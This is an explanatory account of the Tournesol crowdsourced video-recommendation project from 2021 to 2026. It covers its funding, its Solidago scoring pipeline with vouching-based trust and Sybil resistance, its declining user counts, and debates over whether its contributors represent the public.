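The contributors were unlikely to represent the wider public. The team expected young, tech-savvy men to be overrepresented, and the email rule probably favored people from universities and other institutions. The team was considering giving extra votes to members of underrepresented groups and, as El Mhamdi had suggested in 2019, to experts. Either change would depart from the principle that every voter has equal force, and both would depend on personal information that contributors could decline to provide.

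## From volunteer prototype to maintained service, 2021 to 2026

By March 2022, people outside the original group of volunteers were helping to build Tournesol. VentureBeat reported that EPFL had contributed to the open-source code, and that two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, had contributed through their Tech for Good program. The reporter didn't specify the companies' hours or tasks, so their share of the work is unknown.

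The site then offered recommendations in English, French and German. Its developers were working on profile pages for voters, charts of how groups such as journalists had voted, and a way to compare videos without leaving YouTube. The last of these seems to have arrived by version 3.3.1 of the browser extension, from September 2023. That version's description, as reproduced by Firefox Stats, includes an invitation for contributors to compare the videos they have just watched.

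The association had wanted money for developers since 2021. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code repository eventually included links to a campaign on the French crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank, a PayPal account and Tournesol's own donation page. The links show that the association asked for donations, but not how much it raised or whether it could pay anyone.

By mid-2024, the project's GitHub page listed eight repositories. One held code for a mobile app, which in 2021 Hoang had considered the most important step toward a large audience. The repository shows that work on the app had started, but not that many people ever used it. Another held the setup for Plausible Analytics, which counts a site's visitors, on a server that Tournesol ran itself. The developers had archived a third, for a bot that posted on Twitter. Archiving a repository usually means that nobody maintains its code anymore.

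### The scoring pipeline of 2022

The largest documented change was to the scoring software. The 2021 software computed all individual and global scores at once by minimizing a single loss. On 30 October 2022, Hoang and colleagues published a paper on a new pipeline, in which each program works on the results of the one before. They called it permissionless, meaning that anyone can take part without an administrator's approval. The summary in the paper's revision of 15 August 2023 divides the pipeline into four steps, though the first version may have differed in detail.

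The pipeline first sets how much each contributor's vote counts. In 2021 only people with an email address at a trusted institution could affect the global scores, which excluded most of the public. In the new version, these addresses still gave people voting rights, but contributors could also vouch for one another, and an algorithm spread trust through these vouches. A teacher with a Gmail account could gain influence if a colleague at a university vouched for them.

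An attacker with one verified account could open ten fake ones and vouch for them all. If each vouch gave a full vote, the attacker would have eleven votes. To prevent this, trust has to shrink as it spreads. If an account can pass on at most half of its own trust, divided among everyone it vouches for, the ten fake accounts share at most half a vote. Any fake accounts they vouch for share at most a quarter of a vote, the next group an eighth, and so on. The attacker's total never exceeds two votes, however many accounts there are.

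The software then infers individual scores from each contributor's comparisons. The 2021 formula ignored a slider left exactly in the middle, and allowed even a slight preference to push two scores further and further apart. The new pipeline uses a generalized Bradley-Terry model, which treats the slider's position as a measurement of the gap between two videos. For judgments anywhere between −1 and 1, one model in this family gives each comparison the term

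ln(sinh(*t*)/*t*) − *rt*

where *t* is the right-hand video's lead over the left-hand one and *r* is the rescaled slider position, as before. Unlike the old term, this one is usually smallest at a definite gap. With the slider in the middle, the best gap is zero, so a judgment that two videos are equally good pulls their scores together. On the 2021 slider, a position of 60 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6, 75 to about 1.8 and 90 to about 5. A slider at 100 has no best gap, so the model also pulls every score gently toward zero to keep the scores finite. Fageot and colleagues proved that moving the slider in a video's favor never lowers its score, and that a single extra comparison can change the scores only by a limited amount.

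Scores from different people are still hard to combine at this stage because contributors use the slider differently, as the team had noticed in 2021. To address this, the team adapted Mehestan, a voting method for cases in which each voter has scored only a few of the options. If one contributor scores three videos 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 3 and 6, the two differ only in the size of their unit, and tripling the first set of scores makes the sets identical. Mehestan estimates such ratios between a contributor and many others, then combines them with median-like operations so that a few dishonest people cannot distort everyone else's scale.

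It also shifts scores up or down. If someone compares only superb lectures, the least superb will get a low score, since comparisons show only which lecture is better. If other contributors have compared some of the same lectures with weaker videos, the software can move the whole group near the top. This correction works only if the contributors' videos overlap, directly or through other people's comparisons.

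In the final step, the software aggregates the rescaled scores and converts the result into a displayed score of at most 100. The 2021 version already limited how far one person could move a global score, but in that version the global score also influenced the individual ones. Computing individual scores first removes this circularity and makes the protection easier to analyze. The "security guarantees" in the paper's title are limits on how much influence an attacker can gain.

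### Solidago

Hoang and colleagues submitted a third version of the paper on 25 September 2024, although its front page is dated 27 September. They renamed it after the software, Solidago, which had been running on the site since September 2023. Solidago is the botanical name for goldenrod, a relative of the sunflower (*tournesol* in French).

Solidago splits the pipeline into six modules:

1. Assign trust to contributors from their email addresses and the vouches they receive.
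2. Turn trust into voting rights, separately for each video.
3. Learn individual scores from comparisons.
4. Put the individual scores on a common scale.
5. Aggregate them into global scores.
6. Convert the global scores into readable numbers.

Most of this was already present in the four steps, but programmers can now replace one module without rewriting the others. A researcher with a better aggregation rule could test it on the same data, and another community could use the software to score something other than videos. The team had hoped that outsiders would improve the algorithms, and the modular design makes this much easier.

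The team evaluated Solidago on synthetic data, using 100 random seeds. Each seed is a starting number for a random generator and produces a different simulated community of contributors, with its own opinions and comparisons. Repeating the test across many communities makes a good result less likely to be a fluke. The researchers know each simulated person's true preferences, which they can't know with real data, so they can check how well the software recovers those preferences.

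A simulation can show that the mathematics works when people behave as the researchers assume, but not whether real contributors recognize a reliable video or whether viewers are better informed after following Tournesol's recommendations. The paper includes no study of user feedback, so it does not test the project's central promise that its scores identify videos people would be glad to have seen.

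### How much people used it

The 2024 paper reports more than 10,000 users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons, or about 19 comparisons per user. Since each comparison involves two videos, the average video had appeared in about 11. These averages overstate typical activity, and many accounts may never have compared any videos.

Tournesol users run *Tournesol (English)*, a forum on the open-source discussion platform Lemmy, independently of the association. In a 2024 snapshot, the forum had 121 readers and roughly weekly reports, with counts of up to 11,683 English videos in the database. That would be about a third of all videos on Tournesol if the two counts date from around the same time. Most of the others were presumably in French, the language of Hoang's channel.

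The reports mention between 6 and 29 new English videos a week, often around ten. "New" seems to mean recently published, so these figures probably leave out older videos added that week. In the latest week, contributors compared 9 new videos and 31 older ones for the first time, which accounts for the whole increase in the English total from 11,643 to 11,683.

But the reports also count the English videos published in the previous twelve months, and this number fell by 23% over the series, from 2,333 to 1,802. In four of the weeks, no new English video had enough comparisons for Tournesol to recommend it, and the forum usually featured an older one instead. A database that is slow to evaluate new videos is poorly suited to finding the neglected information that Hoang wanted to promote.

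A few people could also have a large effect. One video ranked third among 119 English videos from the previous four weeks based on seven comparisons by four contributors. Better-known videos had more comparisons. The one ranked 12th of all time had 155, from 51 people. The forum's moderator, who joined Tournesol in January 2023, had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos. About half of those videos had no comparisons from anyone else, so no aggregation method can do much more for them than limit the moderator's influence.

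"Today's main limitation, by far, is the lack of data," Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022, adding that the project desperately needed more people to review content. User counts for the browser extension suggest that its audience later shrank.

| Date of count | Extension version | Firefox users | Chrome users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 September 2023 or later | 3.3.1 | 2,647 | 5,326 |
| Spring 2025 | 3.8.2 | – | 4,000 |
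| October 2025 | 3.9.1 | 1,916 | – |
| Mid-May 2026 | 3.11.2 | 1,707 | – |

The oldest row comes from Firefox Stats, which gives no date for its count. The count cannot be earlier than 15 September 2023, when the developers updated the extension to version 3.3.1, and is probably not much later, because they had reached version 3.8.2 by April 2025. The later Firefox figures come from Mozilla's add-on store, which showed 1,916 users in October 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026. The number of Firefox users fell by about 36% from the first count to the last.

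Tournesol's Chrome extension has more users than its Firefox extension, with twice as many in the oldest count. The Chrome Web Store showed 4,000 users in spring 2025, apparently a rounded number, which suggests a decline of roughly a quarter there too. The store figures exclude people who visit the site without an extension. They also do not measure how many people compare videos, since the extension displays recommendations even to viewers without an account.

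### Who the crowd is

VentureBeat's reporter raised another objection in 2022, which more data alone would not answer. People who are passionate about a cause may sign up to make sure their side counts, while others never hear of the platform or lack a computer that runs Chrome. Voters may also favor videos that agree with them or come from a familiar source, regardless of accuracy. The reporter cited a 2020 study of a popular movie ratings dataset. The dataset contained more ratings from men, and an algorithm trained on it could give women less relevant suggestions.

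Hoang acknowledged these problems but considered crowdsourcing a sensible replacement for systems that prioritize engagement, and thus advertising revenue, over almost everything else. He said such systems favor divisive and angering content even when nobody is manipulating them, and that outsiders cannot audit them. The article gives an example from 2019, when Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google computer scientist, found that YouTube was overwhelmingly recommending a video by the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today about the Mueller report, the US government's account of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The video contained false claims and had only 50,000 views, yet the algorithm recommended it over hundreds of more popular videos from independent outlets.

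This reply is strongest on transparency, because outsiders can inspect Tournesol's code and public comparisons for bias in a way that YouTube does not allow. It is weaker as a defense of the scores, because the faults of YouTube's algorithm do not make a small group of volunteers representative.

The later pipeline does little to change this. Suppose 80 of 100 people who rate videos about nuclear power support it, although the public is evenly divided. Rescaling and a median-like rule will limit how much any one of them can sway the result by exaggerating, but the median will still reflect the view of the majority of contributors. Vouching could reinforce the imbalance if people mostly vouch for friends and colleagues who resemble them.

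In 2022 the project was still exploring two possible corrections, extra weight for experts and extra weight for under-represented groups. Neither appears in the four-step summary, which describes voting rights as based on email domains and trust.

Hoang also still doubted that legislation would fix the large platforms. The European Union's AI Act was then a draft, and its provisions on recommendation algorithms had weakened with each revision. In the United States, the Social Media NUDGE Act, which would have directed agencies to find ways to slow the spread of harmful content, had stalled in Congress. Hoang thought such efforts did not go far enough.

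### The project in 2025 and 2026

Tournesol's developers were still at work in 2025, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the main repository on 15 March. By then the repository had 35 tags, which mark versions of the software, and 140 open issues (unresolved bug reports and requests). Other people had made 49 copies of the code to work on separately. The association still provided the extension, according to the Chrome Web Store's listing for the version released on 18 April 2025.

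The developers updated the Firefox extension on 10 August 2025 and again on 7 May 2026. The 2026 release is good evidence that someone was still maintaining the software five years after the association began, even as the number of Firefox users fell. Mozilla's page for the extension still described Tournesol that month as a participatory research project, and carried a call for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part.
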